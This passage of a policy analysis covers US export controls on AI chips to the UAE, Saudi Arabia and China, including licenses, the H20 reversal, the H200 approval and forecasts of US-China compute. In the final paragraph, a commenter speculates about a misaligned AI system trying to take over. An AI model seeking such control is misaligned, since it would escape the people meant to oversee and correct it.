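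Those examples are cloud services, but for advanced chips in large numbers, the Gulf states had no alternative to US suppliers in 2025. Huawei reportedly tried to sell the UAE its AI processors, but it couldn't have supplied enough for a 5-gigawatt campus. Washington was therefore in a strong position to set conditions. Lawfare proposed making chip access depend on limiting Gulf investment in Chinese AI and chip companies and replacing Chinese cloud providers in Gulf governments. Without such conditions, a country could buy American AI technology while continuing to use China's.

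### The licenses of November 2025

Deliveries had to wait for export licenses. Microsoft already had chips in the UAE under licenses from the Biden administration, and in September 2025 it received permission for more. On November 19 the Commerce Department authorized G42 and Humain to buy up to 35,000 GB300 chips each, or the equivalent. By Del Sozzo and colleagues' ratios, 35,000 of these chips have about the same combined TPP as 124,000 H100s. If G42 used them all for one training run at 40 percent of their peak 16-bit speed, the run would pass the diffusion rule's threshold of 10²⁶ operations in about 37 days.

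Still, 35,000 chips was only about a third of G42's yearly share under the preliminary agreement. The department said both companies had to meet strict security and reporting requirements, but it didn't publish the detailed terms. The licenses also limited remote access from China, which became important once the UAE no longer needed licenses.

### War and promotion in 2026

In February 2026 the United States and Israel began air strikes on Iran, which fired missiles and drones at Gulf states that host American forces. The UAE helped the American campaign. On July 10 BIS moved the UAE from the restricted groups D:3 and D:4 to the partner group A:5. In the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), BIS attributed the change to the UAE's role in the war, its export controls and its investments in the United States, which BIS valued at more than $1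 trillion.

Membership in Country Group A:5 normally removes the license requirement for AI chips. BIS kept the requirement for the UAE but exempted a list of buyers, an arrangement that Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) calls an entity-specific approval framework.

| Buyer | Terms for the fastest AI chips after July 2026 |
|---|---|
| UAE government agencies, including the armed forces | No license |
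| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle, xAI and their subsidiaries in the UAE | No license |
| G42 and its subsidiary Core42 | No license until April 6, 2027 |
| MGX, an Emirati state-backed investment firm | License, which BIS intends to review favorably |
| Other companies in the UAE, including state-owned ones | License, unless BIS adds them to the list |
| Humain and other Saudi buyers | License |

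Buyers that don't need a license face no numerical limit. Companies apply to BIS to join the list, and the commerce secretary has 30 days to decide, in consultation with the secretary of state and the president's national security adviser. G42 and Core42 must become American companies by April 6 or apply to keep their status. The rule doesn't define an American company, but Emirati officials have reportedly promised that American investors will own most of G42.

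The sentence about MGX caused a separate dispute. *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026) reports that the firm had used a digital currency from World Liberty Financial, a company linked to the Trump family, to invest $2 billion in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. Senator Elizabeth Warren attacked the decision and wanted Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to testify. According to ServerNews, which summarizes a Wall Street Journal report, Trump disclosed $263 million in income from selling part of his stake in World Liberty. These payments don't show that money bought the rule. BIS had other reasons for it, and Freifeld (2026), in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*, emphasizes the UAE's growing importance to American strategy on Iran.

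Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline*, found that Washington got no new security commitments and no visible concessions on China or Russia in exchange for the upgrade. The UAE had promised in 2025 to cut its AI ties with China, so Washington may have felt that it had already received enough in return. But it also gave up a way to enforce that promise, because when licenses are required, BIS can refuse the next one to a buyer that breaks its word.

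### Diversion to China

Smugglers can take chips out of a Gulf data center, or Chinese customers can use them over a network. David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, dismissed the risk of smuggling in May 2025. He argued that the racks holding these chips weigh about two tons, so they are hard to smuggle and easy for an inspector to count. BIS also has an export control officer in the UAE.

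Audits are a good way to guard against smuggling, but they have to be accurate. Humain expects to fit about 27,000 chips into 84 megawatts. At that rate, a full 5-gigawatt campus would hold about 1.6 million chips, and a 1 percent counting error would amount to 16,000 chips.

Counting racks doesn't show who is using them. Leber and colleagues point out that the limits on Chinese remote access were conditions of export licenses, so they ended for buyers that no longer need licenses. Mondaq notes that a Chinese-owned company in the UAE still needs a license to buy the chips, but a company that rents computing time from G42 doesn't buy any. BIS addressed rented chips in its November 2026 rule.

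Having American companies operate the chips is a better safeguard against misuse in the Gulf than audits. A company such as Microsoft knows its customers, has lawyers in the United States and could lose a great deal by breaking American law. The 2025 agreement reserved 80 percent of the chips for American companies, and the US government depends on G42 to prevent misuse of the rest.

### Theft of model weights

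A data center that runs a frontier model holds a copy of the model's weights, and a spy who copies them gets the model without needing the chips that trained it. The Gulf sales increase this risk because they put American models in countries with close ties to China, where the American government has less authority. Leber and colleagues argue that the July rule made the weights even harder to protect, because state-backed Emirati companies can now host frontier models without the security conditions placed on earlier shipments.

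Combs (2026) reports in *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security* that Talal Al Kaissi, the chief executive of Core42, called some of the commentary on the rule inaccurate. One part of the rule slightly supports him. The eight American companies can now import security equipment such as thermal cameras without a license, but G42 and Core42 need one because BIS exempted them only for AI chips and related computing equipment.

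Having American operators partly answers this objection too. OpenAI has a strong incentive to protect its own weights and can choose which models to keep in Abu Dhabi. But G42 owns the buildings, and the person who controls G42 also advises the UAE's president on national security. An operator can protect a server room from burglars much more easily than from the state it is in. Audits would help if they tested security as well as counting chips, but the July rule doesn't require security tests.

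### Compute for unelected rulers

Chip sales to the Gulf can raise concerns even if no chip or model reaches China. *Silicon Sandstorms*, a paper from the British defense think tank RUSI, warns that Gulf monarchies could use American AI for surveillance, repression or war. Voters in these monarchies cannot remove their rulers, and in the UAE one member of the ruling family oversees national security and controls the country's largest AI company.

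Unlike the diffusion rule, the July 2026 rule has no condition against unlawful surveillance, and it lets Emirati government agencies obtain their own chips. BIS's general restrictions on end uses still apply, but they mainly cover weapons and military intelligence.

Supporters of the sales can argue that refusing them wouldn't have prevented repression, because China will sell hardware good enough for surveillance and ask fewer questions. This argument is reasonable for cameras and message monitoring, but weaker for compute on the scale of a frontier laboratory. China couldn't have supplied that much compute, and such compute could give a small ruling circle military and economic power it would otherwise lack.

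American operators offer some protection because they can refuse a customer or withdraw a service. But a company with billions of dollars in buildings and contracts in Abu Dhabi may hesitate to offend the government. Audits don't help if the owner is using the chips legally. Gulf investment in American data centers may make matters worse by giving the same rulers a stake in the American industry. AGSI, a Washington institute that studies the Gulf, reported that the White House was working on faster security reviews for such investments.

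The sales also spread compute to more countries, which weakens the complaint that export controls concentrate it. But in the UAE, a large share goes to one ruling family.

### Dependence and the Iranian attacks

The UAE's promise to finance data centers in the United States addresses a different worry. *Don't Offshore American AI to the Middle East* (Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, 2025) argued that the United States, having freed itself from Gulf oil, shouldn't become dependent on Gulf computing. If the UAE pays for at least as much capacity in America as it builds at home, the United States keeps its domestic supply, though it could still lose any capacity it had placed in the Gulf.

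During the war, in March 2026, Iranian attacks damaged two Amazon data centers in the UAE and one in Bahrain, and Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted in September. In April, Iran's armed forces released a video threatening Stargate UAE, with a map of its supposed location. Two people familiar with the project later confirmed to Reuters that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and was also a target.

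*UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (Reuters, in The Straits Times, 2026) found that the UAE would probably replace the single campus with a network of sites after the first phase. Officials were considering air defenses and underground construction, and might put the most sensitive data, including military data, inside mountains. G42 said that work was going as planned and that it kept the details under review.

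The attacks strengthened the case against relying on the Gulf, yet Washington responded to the war by relaxing its controls. The July rule makes sense as a reward for an ally, but it doesn't make a data center next to an air base any safer. The new design also weakens one of the arguments for the original campus, which was that a single large site is easy to inspect. Auditors would have more trouble inspecting many sites, some of them underground and used by the military.

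### What stood by December 2026

Telecompaper's *AMD, Cisco and Humain say Saudi AI infrastructure goes live* describes a working installation of AMD processors in Saudi Arabia that serves customers there and abroad. In October Humain announced a further 84 megawatts of Nvidia chips. EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026) reports that installation would begin in the last quarter of 2026 and continue with a newer generation of chips in 2027. An unnamed American customer would use 50 of the 84 megawatts, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026).

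Humain has a far larger target of more than 6 gigawatts, which it says is on schedule despite the war, according to the Saudi business newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah's *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026). Its financing gives a better idea of the pace. In November, Humain signed for loans of up to $667 million. Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026) reports that up to $293 million of this pays for enough chips to fill about 25 megawatts, and up to $373 million pays for electrical connections that could serve a gigawatt.

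G42 had hoped to complete the first 200 megawatts in Abu Dhabi in the third quarter of 2026 (Kamel, 2025, *Stargate UAE's first phase to be completed in third quarter of 2026*). On December 8, it announced that the two buildings were complete (Nagraj, 2026, *UAE–US AI Campus*). The site was only then entering commissioning, the testing that comes before normal operation (Telecompaper, *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus*).

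Those buildings account for 4 percent of the planned 5 gigawatts. At Humain's ratio, they would hold about 64,000 chips, nearly twice as many as G42's November 2025 license allowed it to buy. G42's exemption expires four months after the announcement, so the company will need licenses for most of the chips it hopes to install unless BIS renews the exemption or G42 becomes an American company.

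## The H20 ban and its reversal

The Trump administration argued that selling American chips to the Gulf would keep Chinese ones out. In 2025 it applied a version of this argument to China itself, to justify selling a much weaker Nvidia chip called the H20. The government blocked H20 sales in April and reversed that decision in July. Chinese officials then told companies not to buy the chip.

### A slow chip with a lot of memory

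Nvidia introduced the H20 in late 2023, after BIS blocked the A800 and H800. The chip has 15 percent of an H100's arithmetic speed, but Nvidia kept the fast links between chips and gave it 96 gigabytes of memory, compared with the H100's 80.

The extra memory is useful because a language model has to store a key-value cache as well as its weights. The cache holds intermediate results for every earlier token, and the processor has to read all of it to generate each new token. A 70-gigabyte model leaves 10 gigabytes for the cache on an H100 and 26 on an H20, so on paper the H20 can handle texts more than twice as long, or more than twice as many users at once.

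Reasoning models made this much more important, because the cache grows with every token they generate before answering. Somala estimates in *Ban the H20* that processors use only about 10 percent of their arithmetic capacity when generating tokens, compared with 30 to 50 percent in training. An H20 has enough arithmetic capacity to keep up with an H100 in generating tokens, but not in training.

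Better software can reduce the H20's advantage. DeepSeek found a way to shrink the cache by more than 90 percent, which makes arithmetic the bottleneck again for short and medium-length texts. The H20 still does best on very long texts, such as the records that AI agents build up over many steps.

### The order and the ban

By early 2025 China had roughly a million H20s, and ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered another 1.3 million for more than $16 billion. The Institute for Progress argued that BIS could stop the order without writing a new rule, because the chips would probably go into supercomputers, which existing rules covered. It estimated that the buyers could comply only by spreading the chips over about 500 data centers, with fewer than 2,700 in each. The House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) later estimated that a supercomputer took about 4,550 H20s, in which case the buyers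 would still need nearly 300 sites.

On April 9 the government told Nvidia that it needed a license to sell the H20 to China. The order also covered any chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth or link speed. BIS added memory bandwidth to its published licensing test nine months later. Nellis and Freifeld reported in *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China* that AMD's MI308 came under the same restriction.

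Nvidia had sold $4.6 billion of H20s that quarter before the order arrived, and it couldn't ship another $2.5 billion. It took a $4.5 billion charge for unsold chips and purchase commitments, and expected to lose about $8 billion in sales the next quarter (Nvidia, 2025).

### Selling China the fourth-best chip

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, met President Trump at the White House on July 10. Four days later Nvidia announced that the government had promised to grant licenses for the H20.

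Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick explained the decision on television the next day. He said the United States should sell China enough for its developers to "get addicted to the American technology stack" (Rabello, *Lutnick*, 2025). He described the H20 as roughly Nvidia's fourth-best chip. David Sacks called it a "deprecated chip". He argued that selling it would slow Huawei's growth in the world market (Bloomberg Law, *Trump AI Czar David Sacks Defends Reversal of China Chip Curbs*, 2025).

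Huang had long said that the controls would help Chinese chipmakers and shut American companies out of the market. He told reporters in Beijing that half of the world's AI researchers were in China (Fortune, 2025). In Washington he said that every civilian AI model should run best on American technology. Nvidia had an obvious interest in this argument, though it could still be correct.

This was the "sliding scale" Sullivan had rejected in 2022, which lets China buy better chips as its own improve. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* notes that officials also gave a less strategic reason for the reversal in July. They now said they had always meant the April ban as a bargaining chip, and Lutnick linked its end to Chinese shipments of rare earths. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had told the Senate weeks earlier that there would be no such exchange.

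### Opposition from both parties

On July 28, twenty former officials and security experts wrote to Lutnick to object. They included Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, and Diana Banks Thompson, a Pentagon official under Obama. Their letter, published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025), called the decision "a strategic misstep" and the H20 "a potent accelerator of China’s frontier AI capabilities". They disagreed with Sacks largely because he was comparing the chip with Nvidia's best products. For running models, a comparison with what China could make was more relevant.

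John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on China, argued that the H20 was significantly better than anything Chinese companies were mass-producing (House Select Committee on China, *Moolenaar Warns Against Undermining U.S. AI Advantage in Nvidia-China Review*, 2025). Democrats focused on the use of security rules in trade talks. In a letter published by the Office of Senator Warner (2025), a group of senators objected to trading away technological advantages as negotiating concessions.

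Two senior House Democrats, Raja Krishnamoorthi and Gregory Meeks, argued that the law allows export controls for particular purposes, such as limiting another country's military potential. But the passage they quoted in their letter (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2025) also allows controls that significantly further American foreign policy, and an administration could say that a trade agreement does this. Their complaint was stronger as policy than as law, because China has less reason to believe that a control protects security if the United States will trade it for minerals.

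In August Moolenaar proposed a compromise in which Washington would let China buy chips slightly better than the best it could mass-produce, but would try to limit China's total AI computing power to 10 percent of America's. By Abiri's figures, the United States already had about ten times China's capacity, so the cap would roughly have preserved the existing gap. To enforce it, officials would have needed a reliable count of every AI chip in China, including smuggled and domestically made ones.

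### A 15 percent share for the government

The Commerce Department was slow to issue the licenses, and Huang went back to the White House. In August Trump agreed to speed them up if the government received 15 percent of Nvidia's revenue from H20 sales to China. AMD got similar terms.

The arrangement was legally doubtful. The Constitution forbids taxes on goods exported from any state, and the Export Control Reform Act forbids fees for processing or considering a license application. The government could have replied that the companies had agreed to pay, or that chips shipped from Taiwan to China aren't exported from any state. The second reply might meet the constitutional objection but not the one about fees.

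Officials never put the revenue-share requirement in a regulation. Nvidia's August filing, quoted by Capital Brief, listed any government demand for a share of revenue as a risk to the company. By November, Nvidia's *Form 10-Q* (2025) said officials expected "15% or more" of revenue from licensed sales of its products generally. A 15 percent share would have been $1.2 billion on the $8 billion of H20 sales that Nvidia had expected to lose in a single quarter.

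The payment also made the security policy harder to understand. Giving the Treasury 15 percent of the price wouldn't make the H20 any less useful to China's military, and if the chip was harmless, the government had no security reason to require a license. The payment makes more sense if officials thought the risk was small and wanted to be paid for accepting it, but then future license decisions could depend partly on how much money they would raise.

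### What would keep China dependent

Lutnick's plan depended on Chinese developers finding it hard to leave Nvidia's software. Many write programs for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform. Huawei's alternative, CANN, is newer and harder to use. Rhodium Group expected Chinese companies to prefer Nvidia for the time being because they needed to work quickly and reliably. DeepSeek had to delay the release of a model after it had trouble training it on Chinese chips.

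But DeepSeek's trouble was with training, while the H20 was mainly used for inference, or running finished models. It is generally easier to move a finished model to different hardware than to move a training run, because the new chip only has to run the model, not adjust its weights. Somala reports that DeepSeek got Huawei's 910C chip to 60 percent of the H100's inference performance by tuning the software. The H20 was therefore most useful for the work that developers could most easily move to other companies' chips. A good training chip would have tied them more closely to Nvidia, but it would also have given China more of the capability the controls were meant to deny it.

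Huawei was also working on software to run CUDA-based models on its own chips. Rhodium Group compares this to Huawei's phone system, HarmonyOS, which supported Android apps until the company released a fully independent version in 2024. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* offers weaker evidence of a change in developers' habits. Around major American policy announcements, developers made 0.143 more copies a week of the average China-linked language-model project on GitHub, compared with 0.012 more for American-linked projects. This is consistent with the idea that developers who fear a cutoff look for tools they can't lose access to, but it doesn't show that anyone stopped using Nvidia chips, because open projects can still depend on CUDA.

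H20 sales also had to take customers from Huawei, which they could do only if Huawei had chips to spare. Estimates of Huawei's 2025 output ranged from 200,000 chips to about a million, fewer than the three Chinese companies had ordered from Nvidia. If Huawei could sell everything it made, Nvidia's sales would add to China's computing power without taking any business from Huawei that year.

The dependence argument is stronger as a forecast about later years, when Huawei could make enough chips for the whole market but developers would be used to CUDA. Losing revenue in the meantime would hardly stop Huawei's progress if Beijing was willing to pay for it. Losing users might slow Huawei more, because engineers improve software by learning what goes wrong for customers.

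After Washington cut off the H20 almost overnight in April, even developers who preferred Nvidia had reason to keep a second supplier. Rhodium Group adds that a sliding scale rewards China for supporting its own chipmakers, because each better Huawei chip would lead Washington to allow a better Nvidia chip.

### Beijing tells companies not to buy

The Chinese government also had to let companies buy the chip, and at first the government seemed friendly. Geopolitechs' *China's Mixed Reactions to the H20 Ban Lift* describes a July 15 meeting where Huang and the head of China's official trade-promotion council discussed closer ties between the two countries' AI industries. Energy-efficiency rules from 2024 technically barred new H20 installations, but Chinese companies had kept buying the chips.

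On July 31 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20 contained a "back door" that would let outsiders track it or shut it down. Members of Congress had proposed requiring location checks on exported chips, and Nvidia (2026) links Beijing's public questions to such proposals. The company denied that its chips had any built-in vulnerability. Beijing may have wanted an excuse to favor Huawei, but the proposals gave it a real basis for asking about tracking.

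In August Chinese officials advised the country's companies to avoid the H20, especially for government work. In September China's antitrust regulator reached a preliminary finding that selling inferior chips in China broke a promise Nvidia had made when it bought the networking company Mellanox. American law allowed Nvidia to sell only those inferior chips in China, so obeying it exposed the company to penalties there.

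Jeff Smith and Bryan Burack of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, write in *Supercharging China’s AI capabilities would be a mistake* (Washington Examiner, 2025) that Beijing banned its companies from buying two Nvidia chips, the H20 and the RTX Pro 6000D. But they say it left open the possibility of importing the B30A, a much stronger Nvidia chip that Washington hadn't approved.

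In late August, Nvidia estimated that it could ship $2 billion to $5 billion of H20s to China that quarter if political problems eased, according to Fortune. By mid-November it had taken in about $50 million under its licenses. At the average price in the spring order, that would be about 4,000 chips, fewer than the House committee thought one supercomputer required. The government's 15 percent share of the revenue would have been $7.5 million. In its August 2026 filing, Nvidia blamed Chinese government restrictions for its failure to sell its H20 inventory.

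### Competing explanations

In December 2025, after Washington had also agreed to allow sales of the better H200, Advisor Perspectives (2025) quoted Sacks saying that China was refusing American chips because it wanted to "prop up and subsidize Huawei". He admitted that the plan had been to take customers from Huawei, and he thought the Chinese government had "figured that out". Lutnick had explained much the same plan on television five months earlier. Nvidia said that "three years of overbroad export controls" had helped its foreign competitors, and later said that those competitors had used its absence from China to build their own developer base.

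Smith and Burack concluded the opposite. They wrote that China had spent more than $150 billion on its chip industry since 2014 and would never accept lasting dependence on the United States, whatever Washington sold it. They also argued that making chips for China uses up factory capacity that American buyers need. This argument applies to new production but not to H20s that Nvidia had already made.

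China's investment since 2014 shows that it wanted independence long before the H20 dispute, but it doesn't explain why Beijing discouraged the chip only in the summer of 2025. Chinese companies had bought billions of dollars' worth earlier that year. Beijing's shift after the April ban gives some support to Nvidia's claim that the controls pushed customers away, although Huawei's chips were also improving. The apparent exception for the B30A suggests that Beijing turned down the H20 partly because it hoped to get a better chip.

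Beijing's actions gave opponents of the sale most of what they wanted. Chinese companies went without most of the additional H20s they had ordered, and the Chinese government gave Huawei the protected home market that Sacks had wanted to prevent.

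## The H200 approval

On December 8, 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved customers in China, provided the US government received 25 percent of the money. A month earlier he had decided against selling China the B30A, a half-size version of Nvidia's best Blackwell chip. The H200 belongs to the previous generation, Hopper, but has about 6.7 times the TPP of the H20, which Chinese officials had told companies that summer to avoid. Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), finished just before the announcement, found that 18 of the world's 20 most powerful publicly documented AI chip clusters still ran mainly on Hoppers.

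### What the rule allows

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put the decision into effect on January 15, 2026. Chips below both 21,000 TPP and 6,500 gigabytes per second of memory bandwidth, including the H200 and AMD's MI325X, get case-by-case review if the exporter certifies that it meets a list of conditions. Otherwise the presumption of denial still applies. By AMD's published figures, the MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900, which is probably why BIS set the TPP limit at 21,000.

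One condition caps the total TPP of a product sent to China and Macau at half the total TPP of the same product shipped for use in the United States since its launch. *Regulations and implications of selling NVIDIA's H200 chips*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites a CNAS estimate that Nvidia had sold around two million H200s in the United States, so the cap would be about one million. That is 20 times what the diffusion rule would have allowed Switzerland over three years. Because BIS counts every American sale since 2024, Nvidia had nearly all of this allowance from the first day. AMD has a separate allowance for its own chip.

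Another condition could have blocked almost every sale if BIS had read it strictly. The exporter must certify that the sale won't delay any American customer's order for any of its advanced chips, and that it won't use factory capacity that would otherwise make similar or better chips for American users. The H200 uses the same kind of high-bandwidth memory as Blackwell chips and a similar TSMC process. When memory and TSMC capacity are scarce, making H200s for China means making fewer Blackwells for someone else. This condition is easiest to certify for chips the exporter has already made.

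Before a shipment leaves the United States, an independent American laboratory has to confirm the chips' speed, memory and link bandwidth. The laboratory can test a sample of its choosing. This guards against an exporter sending chips faster than its license allows, but it doesn't control how the buyer uses them.

Under the approval, the chips can't go to military or intelligence users or to weapons programs, and those users can't rent them either. The Chinese buyer has to describe how it screens its own customers and secures the building that houses the chips. The exporter must also give BIS a list of intended remote users from China, Russia, Iran and five other places. BIS says it will routinely confirm parts of these certifications, but much of the information comes from the buyer, and American officials can't inspect a data center in China without Beijing's permission.

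Under a less noticed clause, if the buyer rents out computing power, the exporter must verify that the buyer won't transfer model weights trained on the chips to anyone not named in the license, unless BIS agrees. Alibaba runs a large cloud business and publishes open-weight models. Read literally, the clause would forbid it to publish a model trained on licensed H200s. BIS didn't explain the clause, and enforcing it would be difficult. Still, it is the part of the rule most relevant to misuse by small groups, which depend on published weights.

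### A tariff on chips in transit

The 15 percent share of H20 revenue had looked like a forbidden export tax or license fee. For the H200, the government used an import tariff instead. A law-firm summary on JD Supra describes the tariff as imposed under Section 232 of a 1962 trade law, which lets the president restrict imports on national security grounds. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) notes that the tariff has the same performance thresholds as the export rule.

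The two measures make sense only together. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so the shortest route to a Chinese customer doesn't pass through the United States. But case-by-case review covers only exports from the United States, and the laboratory test must happen there. Nvidia therefore has to import the chips, pay 25 percent, have a sample tested and ship them back across the Pacific.

An import tariff is formally neither an export tax nor a license fee, but Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right* (2026) reports that some commentators consider this one an illegal license fee. Trump announced the payment as part of the deal before anyone had written the tariff, which supports their argument.

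### Forecasts of the American lead

Critics of the sale relied heavily on the Institute for Progress, which tried to estimate how much of the AI compute produced in 2026 each country would get. Its method is easiest to follow in an earlier report on the B30A, Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025). The report converts all chips into equivalents of the B300, Nvidia's best chip at the time, according to their TPP. It assumes that American companies will make the equivalent of 6.89 million B300s in 2026 and Chinese companies 167,000, and that the United States will keep three quarters of the American chips that don't go to China, with its partners getting the rest. With no exports and no smuggling, the American lead is:

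¾ × 6,890,000 ÷ 167,000 ≈ 31

Any American chips that reach China are added to the 167,000. If supply is elastic (manufacturers can make extra chips to meet Chinese demand), the American total stays the same. If supply is fixed, the chips that go to China reduce the number available to everyone else. The institute's scenarios change these assumptions one or two at a time.

| Scenario for 2026 | US compute as a multiple of China's |
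|---|---|
| No exports, no smuggling | 31 |
| China smuggles 4 percent of American output, elastic supply | 11.7 |
| The same, fixed supply | 11.2 |
| China buys 26 percent of Nvidia's planned output as B30As, elastic supply | 4.0 |
| The same, fixed supply | 3.3 |
| China buys 45 percent of Nvidia's planned output as B30As, elastic supply | 2.4 |
| The same, fixed supply | 1.7 |
| China buys 45 percent of all American AI chips, fixed supply | 0.9 |

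The 26 percent is the share of Nvidia's revenue that came from China before the 2022 controls. The 45 percent is based on the assumption that China would stockpile chips as its factories stockpiled chipmaking equipment in 2024.

Smuggling affects these ratios more than the elasticity of supply does, because China's own production is so small in the forecast. This also makes the lead without exports very sensitive to errors in that forecast. If Chinese companies made twice as many chips as the institute expected, that lead would fall from 31 to 15.5, while the lead with B30A sales would fall only from 4.0 to 3.5.

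For the H200 report the institute kept this framework and changed three things. It assumed that China would spend the same money but get only 70 percent as much training compute, since H200s are less cost-effective than Blackwells. It allowed for some smuggling of Blackwells even with H200 sales. And it gave a range, because the American lead grows if developers learn to use 4-bit numbers. A B300 does three times as many operations per second on 4-bit numbers as on 8-bit ones, while an H200 can't calculate in 4 bits.

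In this version, without exports or smuggling, the United States would have 21 times China's new compute if nobody used 4-bit arithmetic, and 49 times if American companies used it fully. With unlimited H200 sales, the lead would be 1.3 to 4.0 times without 4-bit arithmetic and 2.1 to 6.7 times with full American use of it, depending on how much China bought.

Those forecasts were for unlimited sales, but the rule BIS issued five weeks later capped them. A million H200s are equivalent to about 264,000 B300s by the institute's conversion. Adding them to China's 167,000, with elastic supply and no smuggling, gives a lead of about 12, almost the same as in the institute's scenario with smuggling and no legal sales. On an 8-bit measure, each H200 would count for more and the lead would be smaller. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) had argued in December that quantity mattered most, and that a few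 hundred thousand H200-class chips would be very different from several million. The cap was between those figures, but sales up to the cap would still have more than doubled China's supply of new compute.

The H200's quality was also in dispute. ITIF's *Trump Administration Gets H200 Chip Sales to China Right and Wrong* (2025), from a Washington think tank that favors looser controls, pointed out that Nvidia had moved on to Blackwell and that the H200 was no longer its best chip. Nvidia advertised Blackwell systems as having 30 times the H200's performance at inference. The Institute for Progress reduced that figure by three factors. A factor of 2 came from running the Blackwell at 4 bits and the H200 at 8, and a factor of 3.5 came from linking 72 Blackwells tightly together but only eight H200s. The third, a factor of 2.5, adjusted for price. Nvidia had compared single chips, but H200s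 are cheaper and provide about as much memory bandwidth per dollar, so a buyer can make up that part of the gap by ordering more of them. Dividing 30 by all three factors leaves about 1.7.

The second adjustment is the doubtful one because it assumes that Chinese engineers could connect H200s in larger groups, a capability Nvidia once advertised but no longer seems to sell. Experts told the institute that without those connections, an H200 would cost 2.5 to 5 times as much to run for large models at normal response speeds. The institute estimated that an H200 cluster for training would cost about 50 percent more. Either way, the H200 was far closer to the frontier than the phrase "previous generation" suggests, and better than anything China made. It had about 32 percent more processing power and 50 percent more memory bandwidth than Huawei's 910C, and Huawei didn't plan to match it until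 the end of 2027.

### The quarrel over the decision

Jake Sullivan, who had announced in 2022 that the United States wanted as large a lead as possible, told The New York Times that the decision was "nuts" and that his successors were giving away the American advantage. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations argued that no Chinese chipmaker threatened Nvidia, so there was no market to defend, and that China would keep reducing its dependence on American chips whatever it was allowed to buy. He said large sales would let Chinese cloud companies compete abroad with subsidized data centers built on American chips. He was most critical of the precedent, because if the rule of thumb was to sell chips 18 months behind the frontier, Blackwells would qualify by the middle of 2026. As of November 2026, it was still illegal to export Blackwells to China.

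Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, attacked the idea that selling chips ties customers to an American "stack". He argued that developers can move models between chips at modest cost, and that Anthropic already uses chips from three companies. A Chinese laboratory with H200s, he said, would use them to train Chinese models. He saw few ways the decision could turn out harmless, one being that China would refuse the chips.

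The administration's public case was short. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), said in a press release that export controls should change with technology and that controlled sales of the H200 would strengthen "the American technology ecosystem". Trump also cited jobs and revenue for taxpayers, and complained that Biden's rules had made companies waste billions on degraded chips that nobody wanted. He had a point about the waste, since Nvidia made the A800, H800 and H20 only to fit BIS's thresholds, while the H200 needed no redesign. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, was still making the commercial argument in April 2026, when he said in an interview that conceding the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country" (quoted in Technopolis News, *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit*, 2026).

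ITIF made a better argument than either of them. It said the ban had been giving Beijing what it wanted, a home market reserved for Chinese chipmakers. But lifting an American ban doesn't open a market that the Chinese government can close by itself, as it had just done with the H20.

AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* proposed a middle course. Washington would allow sales of chips that match the best ones China can make in commercial quantities, and would set the number sold according to the two countries' relative compute. Nvidia could then compete with Huawei without giving China each new American advance. The H200 would not have qualified, because it is well ahead of Huawei's 910C. However, the proposal would reward China for improving its own chips by letting it buy better American ones.

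### If superintelligence isn't imminent

One defense of the sale came from Brookings in February 2026. It starts by asking, as Sullivan and Tal Feldman had in Foreign Affairs the month before, whether AI will accelerate toward superintelligence or level off for a long time. If the first country to reach superintelligence gains a permanent advantage, and only the best chips can get it there, then delaying a rival by a few years is worth a great deal of lost trade. If AI is leveling off, a delay achieves little. Brookings thought the evidence pointed to a plateau. It wrote that scaling had "hit a wall", that the leading models had become hard to tell apart, and that future progress would come from useful applications. In that case, the controls mostly cost American companies sales and left the market open to Chinese chips.

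The reasoning is sound, but its premise no longer held by late 2026, when AI had made more than modest gains on a few benchmarks. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent succeeded 2.5 percent of the time. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for its model Claude Fable 5.2. OpenAI's models also proved the local smoothing conjecture in October 2026, a problem about waves that had been open since 1991.

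By Brookings's own test, faster AI progress strengthens the case for strict controls, so someone who accepted its argument in February should have been less comfortable with the sale by November. Rapid progress doesn't prove that superintelligence is close, though, or that whoever builds it first will keep a lasting lead. Brookings also gave a reason that doesn't depend on the pace of AI: Chinese companies were building good models despite the controls. It cited Zhipu's GLM-5, which it said relied entirely on Chinese chips.

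### Chips and the risk of war over Taiwan

In an online discussion of the decision, one commenter defended it as a way to prevent a war. The commenter argued that if Chinese leaders believe AI will decide the balance of power and the United States is winning, they have a strong reason to attack Taiwan, where TSMC makes the American chips, before it is too late. Such a war could turn nuclear. Selling China chips would make it less desperate and so less likely to attack. The commenter admitted that more Chinese AI might mean more accidents, but thought a single misaligned system would find it harder to take over if several powerful ones arrived together.

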